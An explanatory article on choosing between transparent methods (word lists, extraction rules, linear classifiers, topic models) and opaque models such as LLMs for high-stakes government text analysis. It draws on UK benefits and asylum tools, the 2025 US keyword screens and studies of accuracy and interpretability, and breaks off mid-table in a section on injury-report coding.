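# Transparent and opaque models for high-stakes government text analysis: how to choose, and what to check

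## What is the choice between a transparent and an opaque model?

Government offices receive more claimants' letters, public consultation replies, complaints, case files and grant applications than their staff can read carefully. Many now use software to sort and condense these documents. Some programs work by steps that a person could follow on paper, such as counting the words on a fixed list. Others are deep networks, which compute an answer from millions or billions of learned numbers. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and follow written instructions. A word list and an LLM may well give the same answer about a letter, but they differ in what an official can say about that answer afterwards. This difference matters most when the answer affects someone's income, safety or right to stay in a country.

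Suppose a benefits office wants its staff to read letters from people at risk of harm first, and finds them with a word list that includes "suicide", "hurt myself" and "no food". One person writes, "Since the payments stopped I have been sleeping at my sister's, and I don't see the point of carrying on." The letter contains nothing on the list, so it waits three weeks with the ordinary post. When the writer complains, an official can compare the letter with the list and show exactly why it waited. The writer can reply that "don't see the point" should be on the list. The office can then add the phrase, run the new list over last year's post and count how many other letters were delayed because the phrase was missing.

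Suppose the office gives the same letters to an LLM, with an instruction to flag any writer who may be at risk. The LLM would very probably flag this letter because it does not depend on exact phrases, which is the main reason to use it. But it will miss some other letter, and when that writer complains, the official can show only the instruction, the letter and the answer "not at risk". If the official asks the LLM for its reasons, it will give a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The office can reword the instruction until the LLM flags the missed letter, but nobody can tell from the new wording which other letters will gain or lose a flag. To find out, the office would have to run all the letters again and have people check the results.

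The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one transparent tool and one opaque one. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithmic tools, describes a program that checks about 2 million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit, a state benefit. The program searches each message for listed words and phrases, multiplies what it finds by weights, and flags the message if the resulting probability passes a threshold. The department considered LLMs for this but does not currently use them. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the opaque tool, which uses a deep network called BART, with about 406 million learned numbers, to process some 25,000 scanned paper documents a day. It lists writers who may be vulnerable, each under a theme such as financial hardship or domestic abuse. The department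 considered hand-written matching rules as an alternative. It calls the theme a "rationale" for the flag, but the theme shows staff only what the letter seems to be about, not which words led to the flag.

### Four tasks

Flagging letters is a case of sorting texts into categories. Governments also use software to find themes, to extract facts and to summarise.

Finding themes means discovering what a body of text is about without categories fixed in advance. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families under its care for too long. To see which goals recurred in caseworkers' notes and family plans, they ran a topic model, which uses statistics to group words that tend to occur together. They then used an LLM to find which of those themes appeared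 in individual notes, running it on local machines because the notes were sensitive. The tools could signal progress on a case or a drift from its plan. They failed to identify the turns in a case that take social work training to recognise, which is where the practitioners would have wanted help.

Extraction is a more modest task. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* describes a tool that picks out the address and reference number from child maintenance letters returned undelivered.

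The highest-stakes example of summarising comes from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, which uses an LLM to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In the ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. Specialists read every summary before it was used in the pilot, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

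### Readable in itself, or explained afterwards

A model is transparent if a person can read and recompute every step from text to output. It is opaque, or a black box, if those steps are too complex to follow or its owner keeps them secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguish the two in much the same way.

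A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret, and publishing it removes only the secrecy. Anyone can download BART, but no one can make sense of it by reading its 406 million numbers. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is opaque because its maker does not disclose the formula. It takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that three published if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict equally well.

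A model can also be transparent to one person and opaque to another. An analyst at DWP can recompute the flag on any Universal Credit message, but the claimant who sent it cannot, because the public record doesn't include the phrases or their weights. Transparency depends on the model's size too. Rudin treats transparency as a matter of degree and notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A reader can take in a list of ten weighted phrases at a glance, but with ten thousand can only recompute one result at a time.

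Many developers keep the black box and add an explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. Rudin objects that if an explanation matched the black box exactly, the black box would be unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and an official handling a complaint does not know whether the case is one of those. The second model can also match the outputs for different reasons. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the US data. A rule based on race could imitate that model fairly well, but it would wrongly suggest that the model used race.

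The argument is slightly overstated. "Take out this sentence and the flag disappears" can be a true, though partial, explanation of a black box's output. But a word list is still different, because the list is itself the explanation and there is no separate explanation to doubt.

### What makes a use high-stakes

Machine learning developed through work on problems such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where errors do little harm. But in a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or one miss could be too many, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. Whether a use is high-stakes depends on how much it can affect a person's rights, money or safety, how hard the harm is to undo, and how much weight officials give the output.

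Canada's federal government scores its automated systems on the first two. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". If a letter about a change of address goes astray, an apology and a correction will fix it, but if a letter from someone considering suicide is missed, the writer may die. DWP lists appeals as not applicable to its letter scanner on the ground that the output does not affect anyone's benefit. That is true, but it covers only money. The stakes are lower because ordinary casework on every letter continues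 as before, so a letter the scanner misses is still read, but without priority.

It is harder to establish how much the output counts in the decision. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), in its *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, asks whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. OPM says an output generally is not one if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is broader and covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make it.

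The asylum summaries show that a formal rule may not settle how much people rely on a model. In April 2026 the responsible minister told Parliament that the tool cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must read all the evidence (*Asylum*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This is slightly overstated, since a good summary might also help someone read the full transcript faster, and users in the Home Office pilot described it as a refresher. But nobody has measured how closely caseworkers read the transcript when they have a summary. The pilot relied on asking them, and none of the 11 people interviewed felt that the summary had influenced a decision.

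Meanwhile, all asylum caseworkers have been given the tool. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by a British campaign organisation, found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the ministry does not tell claimants about the tool. According to Illingworth's account of the ministry's disclosures, 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. A wrong refusal can send someone back to danger, so until there is evidence that caseworkers read more than the summary, it makes sense to treat this use as high-stakes in every respect.

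### A rule for choosing

Jin and Mihalcea (2023), in *Natural Language Processing for Policymaking*, a handbook chapter on software that analyses language, propose a way to choose. They start from the position that such software should compile information for officials and not recommend policy. Within that limit they suggest a preference for transparent models where these "can do the work well", and they name topic models, dictionaries and linguistic rules. Where only deep learning performs well enough, they ask for additional work of several kinds:

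- performance analysis, for instance a study of how far the model's decisions correlate with human judgement;
- error analysis, covering the types of error, the ways the model fails and any bias towards particular groups;
- interpretability studies, which try to find out which parts of a text drove the output or what happens inside the network.

One of their reasons is that deep text classifiers can be fragile. A small paraphrase, which leaves the meaning alone, may change the answer.

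Jin and Mihalcea also accept tasks with "well-controlled outputs", such as extraction that only selects parts of the original text. This is useful because a clerk can check the output even if the tool is a black box, for example by looking for an extracted reference number on the letter. The asylum summaries had no such control because, in the pilot, they did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers left that feature out to keep the tool simple.

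The proposal is more a sound order in which to ask questions than a decision procedure. It takes up a few sentences of the chapter, and its wording is tentative ("There could be a preference"). It sets no threshold for doing the work well and does not cover what an agency should do if the opaque model fails its checks.

To ask whether a model does the work well, an agency needs a measure. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right. Recall is the share of right labels that the model found. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

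F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DWP reports that its Universal Credit tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024. At those rates, if 1,000 messages in a batch were urgent, the tool would flag 797 of them and miss 203. It would also raise about 4,412 false alarms, making about 5,209 flags in all. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.26. This is well below their ordinary average of 0.475 because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure.

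An F1 of 0.26 is very low, but it may be tolerable for this job. F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, even though a miss can leave a person in danger waiting, while a false alarm only means that a caseworker looks early at a message someone would have reviewed anyway. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the tool labels correctly, would be far more misleading. The department developed the tool on 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 others, so a program that never flagged anything would label about 99% of them correctly.

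All these figures also depend on whose labels are treated as correct. DWP used staff flags for training and testing, but those staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words. An urgent message in unusual language could therefore be labelled non-urgent, and recall measured against those labels would not count it as a miss if the model failed to flag it.

Changes in the field since 2023 have made the second half of the proposal harder to carry out. For a task with its own categories, the deep model Jin and Mihalcea mainly had in mind was a trained classifier, though they also mentioned prompting a general model to score texts. To build a classifier, people label some documents by hand, the network learns from most of them, and the analyst tests it on the rest. Agencies now usually instruct a general LLM instead. Much of its appeal is that it needs no labelled documents to start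 work, but this means the agency has no test set unless it decides to make one.

BART falls between the two. It computes the probability that a letter implies a sentence such as "this letter is about financial hardship", so it can sort letters into themes it wasn't trained on. Before launch, DWP tested and tuned it using at least 15 artificial documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters. Staff reviewed the output daily once it was running, but the public record includes no precision or recall figures.

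Looking inside the network has also become harder. According to Open Rights Group, the asylum tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the ministry uses through Microsoft's cloud. Customers with this kind of access can send and receive text but cannot examine the network's internal states. They can still test the model by giving it a transcript and comparing what it returns, but outsiders cannot repeat that test because the ministry has not published its instructions to the model.

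## How do dictionaries, rules, linear classifiers and topic models work, and where do they go wrong?

The four common transparent methods all start by discarding most of what a letter contains. A dictionary method keeps only the words on its list, and a rule-based extractor keeps only the text that matches a pattern. Linear classifiers and topic models usually keep a count of every word but not their order. These methods are readable because what remains is simple enough for a person to recompute, but many of their mistakes come from discarding the rest.

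### Dictionaries

A dictionary method needs a word list and a formula. The simplest formula is a share:

score = listed words in the text ÷ all words in the text

If a 200-word complaint contains six words from a list of negative words, it scores 0.03. The office can then rank complaints by score or flag everything above a threshold. A keyword screen, the crudest version, flags any text with one or two matches, whatever its length. Anyone who has the list can check a result by hand. But matching words against a list doesn't distinguish between their different senses, and a word that signals trouble in one kind of document may be routine in another.

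A word list built for one field can misclassify words in another. Finance researchers had been judging the tone of company reports with a Harvard list of negative words built for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) added inflected forms to the list, such as "accidents" for "accident", which expanded it from 2,005 words to 4,187. They then searched for these words in 50,115 annual reports that US firms filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in a company report made up 73.8% of the matches. Six bookkeeping terms (tax, costs, capital, cost, expense and expenses) accounted for almost 23%. The list also counted the "vice" in "vice-president" as negative.

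The 73.8% is a share of word occurrences, not of entries on the list, and it depends on Loughran and McDonald's judgment of which words are negative in finance. Few readers would dispute their judgment that "tax" is not. A tax office that used the Harvard list to detect complaints in its mail would count every "tax" as a sign of complaint.

Some of these errors only add noise to the scores. Nearly every firm mentions tax, so counting the word as negative raises almost every firm's total. Words that are common in one industry and rare elsewhere cause a worse problem, because they make a ranking of firms by negative tone partly a ranking by industry. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the negative count in Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation's 1999 report, and "cancer" was the tenth most common "negative" word among drug companies. In the same way, a health regulator's letters would look angrier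 than a parks department's, however the writers felt.

To fix this, Loughran and McDonald made a list of negative words for financial reports. They examined every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports and kept those that are usually negative in finance, along with their inflections. The list had 2,337 words, about half of them also on the Harvard list. Among the additions were "restated", "litigation" and "felony". To compare the lists, they sorted the reports into five groups by proportion of negative words and looked at each firm's share price over the four days from filing. Returns showed no pattern across the groups with the Harvard list. With the new list, firms whose reports were more negative had lower returns, but the correlation was only −0.021, against −0.004 for the Harvard list. This is a weak test of whether a list captures tone, because share prices depend on so much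 else, but it does show a difference between the two lists.

A better formula can also repair some of the damage. In a plain count, a word that appears ten times has ten times the influence of a word that appears once, and a word found in every document counts as much as a rare one. A standard correction called tf.idf weighting dampens both effects. In Loughran and McDonald's version, each listed word that appears in a report gets this weight:

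weight = (1 + log tf) ÷ (1 + log a) × log(N ÷ df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the report, a is the average count of the words in that report, N is the number of reports and df is the number of reports containing the word. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so the last factor cuts its weight to about a tenth. "Aggravates" appears just ten times in the whole collection, so the last factor multiplies its weight by more than 8. With these weights the two lists gave similar results, since many of the misleading Harvard words are very common. The weighting also makes the scores somewhat less transparent, because nobody can recompute the score of one report without counts from all the others.

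Negation is harder to repair. "Did not benefit" is bad news but contains a positive word. Loughran and McDonald dealt with this by checking for "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" in the three words before a positive word. That rule handles "did not benefit" but misses "failed to benefit". *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (Loughran and McDonald, 2015) later tested another general list, Diction, and found that "not" and "no" alone made up over 45% of the words that Diction counted as pessimistic in company reports.

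The 2011 study used the Harvard list because it was public, so the researchers could see exactly which words drove the totals. With a secret list, they could have learned that the scores did not track share prices, but not that "tax" and "vice" were among the causes.

### The American keyword screens of 2025

The stakes were higher in 2025, when US federal agencies used word lists to decide what to delete and what to stop funding after President Trump ordered them to end work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

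On 26 February the Defense Department told the armed services to remove content promoting DEI from their websites by 5 March. According to officials in MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), the department relied largely on a search for dozens of words, including "gay", "bias" and "female". When a page contained one of them, the program added "DEI" to its web address, which led to the page's removal. This method is a keyword screen, although the officials spoke of artificial intelligence.

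The errors came to light because the department had compiled a database of the images to comply with archiving law, and the Associated Press obtained it. Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, found that it included images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It also included pictures of a dredging project in California, apparently because an engineer in them had the surname Gay, and a photograph of biologists recording the weight, size and gender of fish. The reporters had to infer which words had matched, and they could not explain some entries, including a Marine Corps picture whose title was only about weightlifting.

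The Defense Department's new "Rapid Response" account called the Enola Gay story "fake news" on 7 March. Within two weeks, an official conceded in Louisville Public Media's *Pentagon restores webpages of Black veterans, Navajo Code Talkers and others* (2025) that search terms such as "gay" had led to the Enola Gay images being flagged. Another official, in ABC7's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*, blamed the search terms for the removal of a page about Robinson's army service. The department restored that page and some others, but officials warned that many posts might be permanently lost.

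The word list was only part of the trouble. Staff were often unsure what to do once the search had found a word, and they leaned towards removing pages because a missed one could get a commander fired. Officials were also still waiting to hear whether a military "first", such as the first female fighter pilot, counted as history or as DEI, a question no word list could have settled.

The screening of research grants began with a Senate list. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's staff named 3,483 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants as promoting DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They searched project descriptions for 699 terms, according to ProPublica, which found that a project on mint plants matched on "diversify" and "female". According to a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats, who opposed the exercise, Cruz's staff removed grants with only one match from the list. They read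 fewer than half of the flagged grants and judged 2% of those they read to be mistakes. The Democrats' examples of mistakes included grants that mentioned biodiversity or "female" leopard seals.

An outside check produced a very different error rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reviewed the abstracts of 100 grants chosen at random from the database and found that 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between 2% and 40%. Most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as a correct match. About nine in ten of the blog's false positives contained a routine sentence about outreach, and someone who regards any such outreach as DEI would count them as correct matches.

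That sentence is so common because the law encourages it. NSF must judge every proposal partly on its "broader impacts", and one of the seven goals Congress listed is to increase the participation of women and underrepresented groups in science. One flagged grant, to Villanova University, pays for research on how fluid moves around the brain during a concussion. Near the end, its description mentions a Girl Scouts day and an academy for underrepresented minorities. The search was detecting the conventions of grant applications as much as the subject of the research, just as the word "mine" had identified an industry.

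Scientists spotted many of these cases within days of the database's release in February 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a researcher who was surprised to find in it her grant for a broadcast in which schoolchildren shared a solar eclipse. Undark (2025) reported on another whose project was meant to help throat cancer patients recover from radiation.

The list spread despite the publicity. Higher Ed Dive reported from court filings in 2026 that NSF had taken its search terms from the Cruz report and used them to choose which grants to cancel "using general criteria", without assessing each one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) worked from a shorter list. It cancelled an $800,000 study of discrimination and health among older gay men because the title contained "structural racism". It also cut a project on diabetes in pregnancy among Asian Americans over the phrase "health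 equality", according to a second article in Higher Ed Dive.

NIH could name the phrase behind a cut in some cases. NSF gave the court a list of the grants it had cut but did not tie particular words to them. A keyword screen can record its matches with almost no extra work, and without that record a readable rule loses much of its benefit. A researcher could search the project description for the published terms and guess which ones mattered, but NSF had also used terms about misinformation that it did not list. Word lists also may not explain every cut. LAist's *White House admits it used keywords* reported that NIH said it was possible that DOGE, the short-lived cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk, had used AI to pick grants.

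Researchers at the University of California sued, and several agencies admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to filings quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment* (2026). An appeals court held that the cuts at NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). A list with no false positives, which caught only the grants the administration wanted to cut, would have run into the same problem. The list's readability helped here too, because written search terms are evidence of what an agency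 was looking for.

### Extraction rules

A rule-based extractor looks for a shape instead of particular words. Programmers usually write the shape as a regular expression, a compact code for patterns of characters. This one finds sums of money in British letters:

`£[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})*(\.[0-9]{2})?`

From left to right, the rule requires a pound sign and one to three digits. It then allows any number of groups of a comma and three digits, followed by an optional decimal point with two digits. It finds £85, £1,250 and £1,250.00. The notation is ugly, but a person who has learned it can work out by hand what the rule will do with any text.

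The rule misses "1,250 pounds", "twelve hundred quid" and "£ 85" with a space after the sign. These omissions are visible because the office gets a blank where it expected a sum. The rule also returns some wrong sums. If someone types "£1250" without a comma, it stops after three digits and returns £125. From "£1.2 million" it returns £1. Both results look like ordinary sums, so a clerk skimming the column would probably not notice the errors.

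A programmer can fix each of these once someone has thought of it. But a looser pattern lets in new errors. If the pound sign becomes optional, for example, the rule also matches years, house numbers and case references. Dates can also be ambiguous. A pattern of two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by slashes, will find 03/04/2025, but the match does not show whether the writer meant 3 April or 4 March.

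A rule can find the right characters without identifying what they refer to. The rule returns both sums from "My rent is £650 and I am £1,250 behind", but doesn't indicate which is the debt. A second rule could take the sum nearest to "behind", "owe" or "arrears", but it would also report a debt for a tenant who writes, "I am not £1,250 behind, whatever the council says."

The difficulty grows when the office wants to know who did what to whom, a task called event extraction. Jin and Mihalcea give the example of the headline "Israel bombs Hamas sites in Gaza", from which a program should extract the two parties, the action and the place. A hand-written pattern built around the verb "bombs" would miss the same event in the headline "Air strikes hit Gaza". Jin and Mihalcea note that researchers can train a model to find their own event types, using texts in which people have marked the events.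 Hand-written rules work best where an institution controls the format. For example, a British National Insurance number is always two letters, six digits and a final letter.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives every word a weight, which a program learns from examples. Here is an invented one for a housing office that wants to find urgent letters. It knows three words: "eviction" has a weight of +1.8, "urgent" +0.9 and "thank" −0.7. There is also a constant of −2.0, which is the score of a letter containing none of them. For a letter that contains "eviction" and "urgent", the program adds up:

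z = −2.0 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 0.7

It then converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) = 0.67

If the same letter also contains "thank", the score falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50. The three words give these results, among others:

| Words in the letter | Score | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | −2.0 | 0.12 |
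| urgent | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| eviction, thank | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| eviction | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| eviction, urgent, thank | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| eviction, urgent | 0.7 | 0.67 |

If the office flags letters above 0.5, it won't flag a letter that mentions an eviction and ends with thanks, or one that mentions an eviction without calling it urgent. An official can see both problems by reading four numbers. Each word multiplies the odds by e raised to its weight, so "eviction" makes them six times as high and "thank" cuts them in half. A letter with "eviction" and "urgent" has odds of 2 to 1, and adding "thank" lowers them to 1 to 1.

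The weights come from letters that people have already labelled. The program begins with every weight at zero, computes a probability for each letter and corrects itself a little after each error. In the simplest procedure, it changes the constant and the weight of each word present by the same amount:

change = step size × (label − p)

The label is 1 for an urgent letter and 0 for any other. Suppose the classifier is being trained on a letter that contains all three words and that staff have labelled urgent. Its probability is 0.50, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the constant and all three weights rise by 0.05 each, which raises the score to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. After many passes over thousands of letters, "thank" ends up with a negative weight if letters containing it were less often urgent than their other words would suggest, even though no one decided that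 polite letters should wait. An official who dislikes this effect can set the weight to zero, run last year's letters again and see which results change.

The classifier uses only which words are present, so it gives "The council has cancelled the eviction" the same score as "The eviction is tomorrow". Adding two-word phrases such as "cancelled eviction" to the features helps a little, but it also adds many more weights to read.

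The weights can mislead even a careful reader. If "eviction" and "notice" nearly always appear together, the labelled letters contain almost no information about how to split the weight between them. Weights of 1.8 and 0 fit about as well as 0.9 and 0.9, or 2.5 and −0.7. An official who reads the last pair might conclude that a notice makes a letter less urgent. The total accurately shows how the model scored the letter, but a single weight is weak evidence of what matters in tenants' lives.

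The probability can also be wrong, even when every weight is visible, because the constant depends on how common urgent letters were in the training set. Offices often train on equal numbers of urgent and ordinary letters, since urgent ones are scarce. If only one letter in a hundred is urgent in the incoming post, the odds from such a model are about 99 times too high. An official who took the letter's score of 0.67 to mean a two-in-three chance of urgency would be badly wrong, because the actual probability is about 0.02. The ranking of the letters is unaffected, so the model may still be useful for deciding what to read first.

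### Topic models

With the other methods, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A topic model starts from the documents alone, which is why the Canadian child welfare agency could use one to see which goals recurred in its caseworkers' notes. One of the most widely used is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It assumes a simple story about how documents come into being:

1. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about repairs, "damp" and "boiler" have high probabilities and "landlord" a lower one.
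2. Each document gets its own random mix of topics, for instance 70% rent and 30% repairs. The mix comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 100%.
3. For every word in the document, chance picks a topic according to the mix, and then picks a word according to that topic.

No one writes letters like this, but the story makes it possible to calculate how probable any text is. If "damp" has a probability of 0.01 in the rent topic and 0.08 in the repairs topic, then the chance that any given word of the example letter is "damp" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.031. The program has only the finished documents, so it searches for topics and mixes that would make those documents probable.

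A topic model produces two tables, one with the probability of each word in each topic and the other with the share of each topic in each document. Both can be inspected, but they are large. One newspaper collection in the experiment below has a vocabulary of 8,269 words, so with fifty topics the first table would hold 413,450 numbers. In practice, people read only the five or ten most probable words of each topic.

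The analyst usually chooses the number of topics. With ten, rent and repairs might merge into a single housing topic, and with a hundred, damp and boilers might become separate topics. Neither result is wrong. An exact calculation is not feasible, so the program typically starts from random values and improves them until small changes no longer help. A different random start can give different topics, with one split in two or a small one missing. Fixing the random start makes a result repeatable but no more correct. It is more useful to run the model twenty times and rely only on topics that keep recurring.

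Topic models also don't name their topics. One analyst might label the topic "heating, cold, boiler, bill, winter" as "broken boilers" and another as "fuel poverty". A minister would respond to the first with a repair programme and to the second with a subsidy. The analyst can't choose between the names from the tables alone and has to read a good number of letters with a high share of the topic. The name the minister sees is therefore a human judgement, even though every number behind it can be inspected.

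Statistical fit may not be a reliable guide to some of these choices. Jin and Mihalcea mention that an analyst can set the number of topics using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether models that fit better also make more sense to people. They fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and measured how well each model predicted articles not used to fit it.

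They then paid online workers to play a game called word intrusion, in which each worker saw six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Five were the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If a topic makes no sense, people can only guess. For a topic with the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", although it was one of the topic's top words and not the intruder.

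The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together more often than chance, usually predicted new articles best, but its topics did worst with the human judges. Adding topics also tended to improve the predictions while making the intruders harder to spot. In a second test, workers saw the title and opening of an article with four topics and had to choose the topic that did not belong. They tended to agree with the model on articles about one specific thing, such as the dance "Lindy Hop", and to disagree on broad ones such as "Book". A complaint about damp, rent and a rude member of staff is also broad, so people may disagree with the model about its topics too.

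The experiment covered only edited prose and judges with no special knowledge. Chang and colleagues concluded that people can make sense of many topics and that the models are suitable for exploring a collection. But the results are a good reason not to choose the number of topics by fit alone. An agency could run the same test with its own staff in an afternoon and drop the topics that fail, though a topic that passes could still have the wrong name.

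### Mistakes that leave no trace

Transparency makes errors possible to find, but the Harvard list and the grant screens show that errors can still be common. It helps much more with false alarms than with misses. A false alarm leaves a flagged document and a matching word to check, and often someone with a reason to complain. Scientists could look themselves up in the Cruz database, but it listed only matches, so no one could use it to find grants the search had missed.

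For a benefits office looking for people in danger, the misses matter more, and to find them someone has to read letters that the tool did not flag. If about 1% of messages are urgent, then at the precision and recall that DWP reports for its Universal Credit tool, roughly one unflagged message in 470 is urgent. Staff would have to read about 4,700 unflagged messages to find ten such misses.

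## How much accuracy does a transparent model give up?

Word lists, linear classifiers and topic models discard information that a deep network keeps, which could make them less accurate. But Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. On such data, Rudin says, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that scored the housing letters. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in some fields, such as recognising images.

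An early workshop version of the paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), made an exception for images, speech and "some natural language processing tasks", meaning work with human language. The later version drops that exception but limits the claim to structured data, such as tables, which has much the same effect for text such as letters. Citing Rudin to show that a word list will analyze letters as accurately as a deep network stretches the argument.

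Rudin also proposes "a possible mandate" that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Following this rule sacrifices no accuracy, so it doesn't help an agency decide how many points of accuracy to give up for a model it can read. A weaker proposal in the same paper would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the task. This may be more useful for text, since the agency would at least know how much accuracy it would be giving up.

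### Why accurate simple models might exist

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect transparent and opaque models to tie. Suppose the best known model for a task is right 90% of the time. Rudin calls the set of all possible models that are nearly as accurate, say right at least 89% of the time, the Rashomon set. Because limited data can't identify one best model, this set may be large, and its members may disagree about many individual cases. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some models that a simple one could imitate closely. If it does, a simple, accurate model exists, although finding it may take a lot of computing.

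In the housing example, several pairs of weights for "eviction" and "notice" fitted the letters about equally well, so the office could choose the pair that made most sense to its staff. Rudin also reports that very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. But Rudin only "suspects" that large sets of about equally accurate models are common, and the argument works only if a simple model can express the right answer.

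A transparent model sometimes can't match an opaque model's accuracy on text. In *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, a talk about coding injury reports, Oh (2024) contrasts "A man fell on a car" with "A car fell on a man". The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that only counts words must give them the same code, and at least one code will be wrong. More training data can't fix this. Counting pairs of adjacent words helps only when the words that matter are next to each other.

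Rudin also points out that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the simple one they compare it with, which makes the gap look larger than it is. She adds that most comparisons use a fixed dataset, whereas people who can read a model may notice faults in the data and fix them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but the team gained much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data.

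*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy. It found no direct trade-off, but it also didn't find that interpretable models were easier to explain. Officials may therefore misunderstand a model even when they can see every step. This only partly weakens the case for transparency, because an analyst with enough time can still recompute a result and correct the word that caused it.

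### Injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics provides one of the best tests on government text, because human coders, a linear classifier and a neural network all coded the same injury reports. Its survey of workplace injuries collects about 300,000 short descriptions a year. Measure's *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (2017) includes a sample report from a nurse with a strained lower back: "Patient slipped and employee tried to catch her." Each report needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (whatever did the harm) and, in some cases, a secondary source.

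The bureau's transparent model used a separate logistic regression for each of the five main codes, adding up learned weights for words, pairs of neighbouring words and facts such as the employer's industry. The neural network built each word from its letters, read the words in order and assigned all the codes together. Both learned from the same pool of about 1.3 million reports that the bureau had already coded. Logistic regression had a slight advantage because Measure retrained it on the whole pool, but trained the network on 1.2 million reports and kept the other 100,000 only to check its progress.

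For the test, Measure took 1,000 other reports, hid their codes and had three experts in different regions code each one independently. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. The table shows the percentage of codes that matched the final answers. The staff column is for the bureau's original manual coding, which had already gone through automatic checks and review.

| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network | Gap between the models |
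|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 2.8 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 3.5 |
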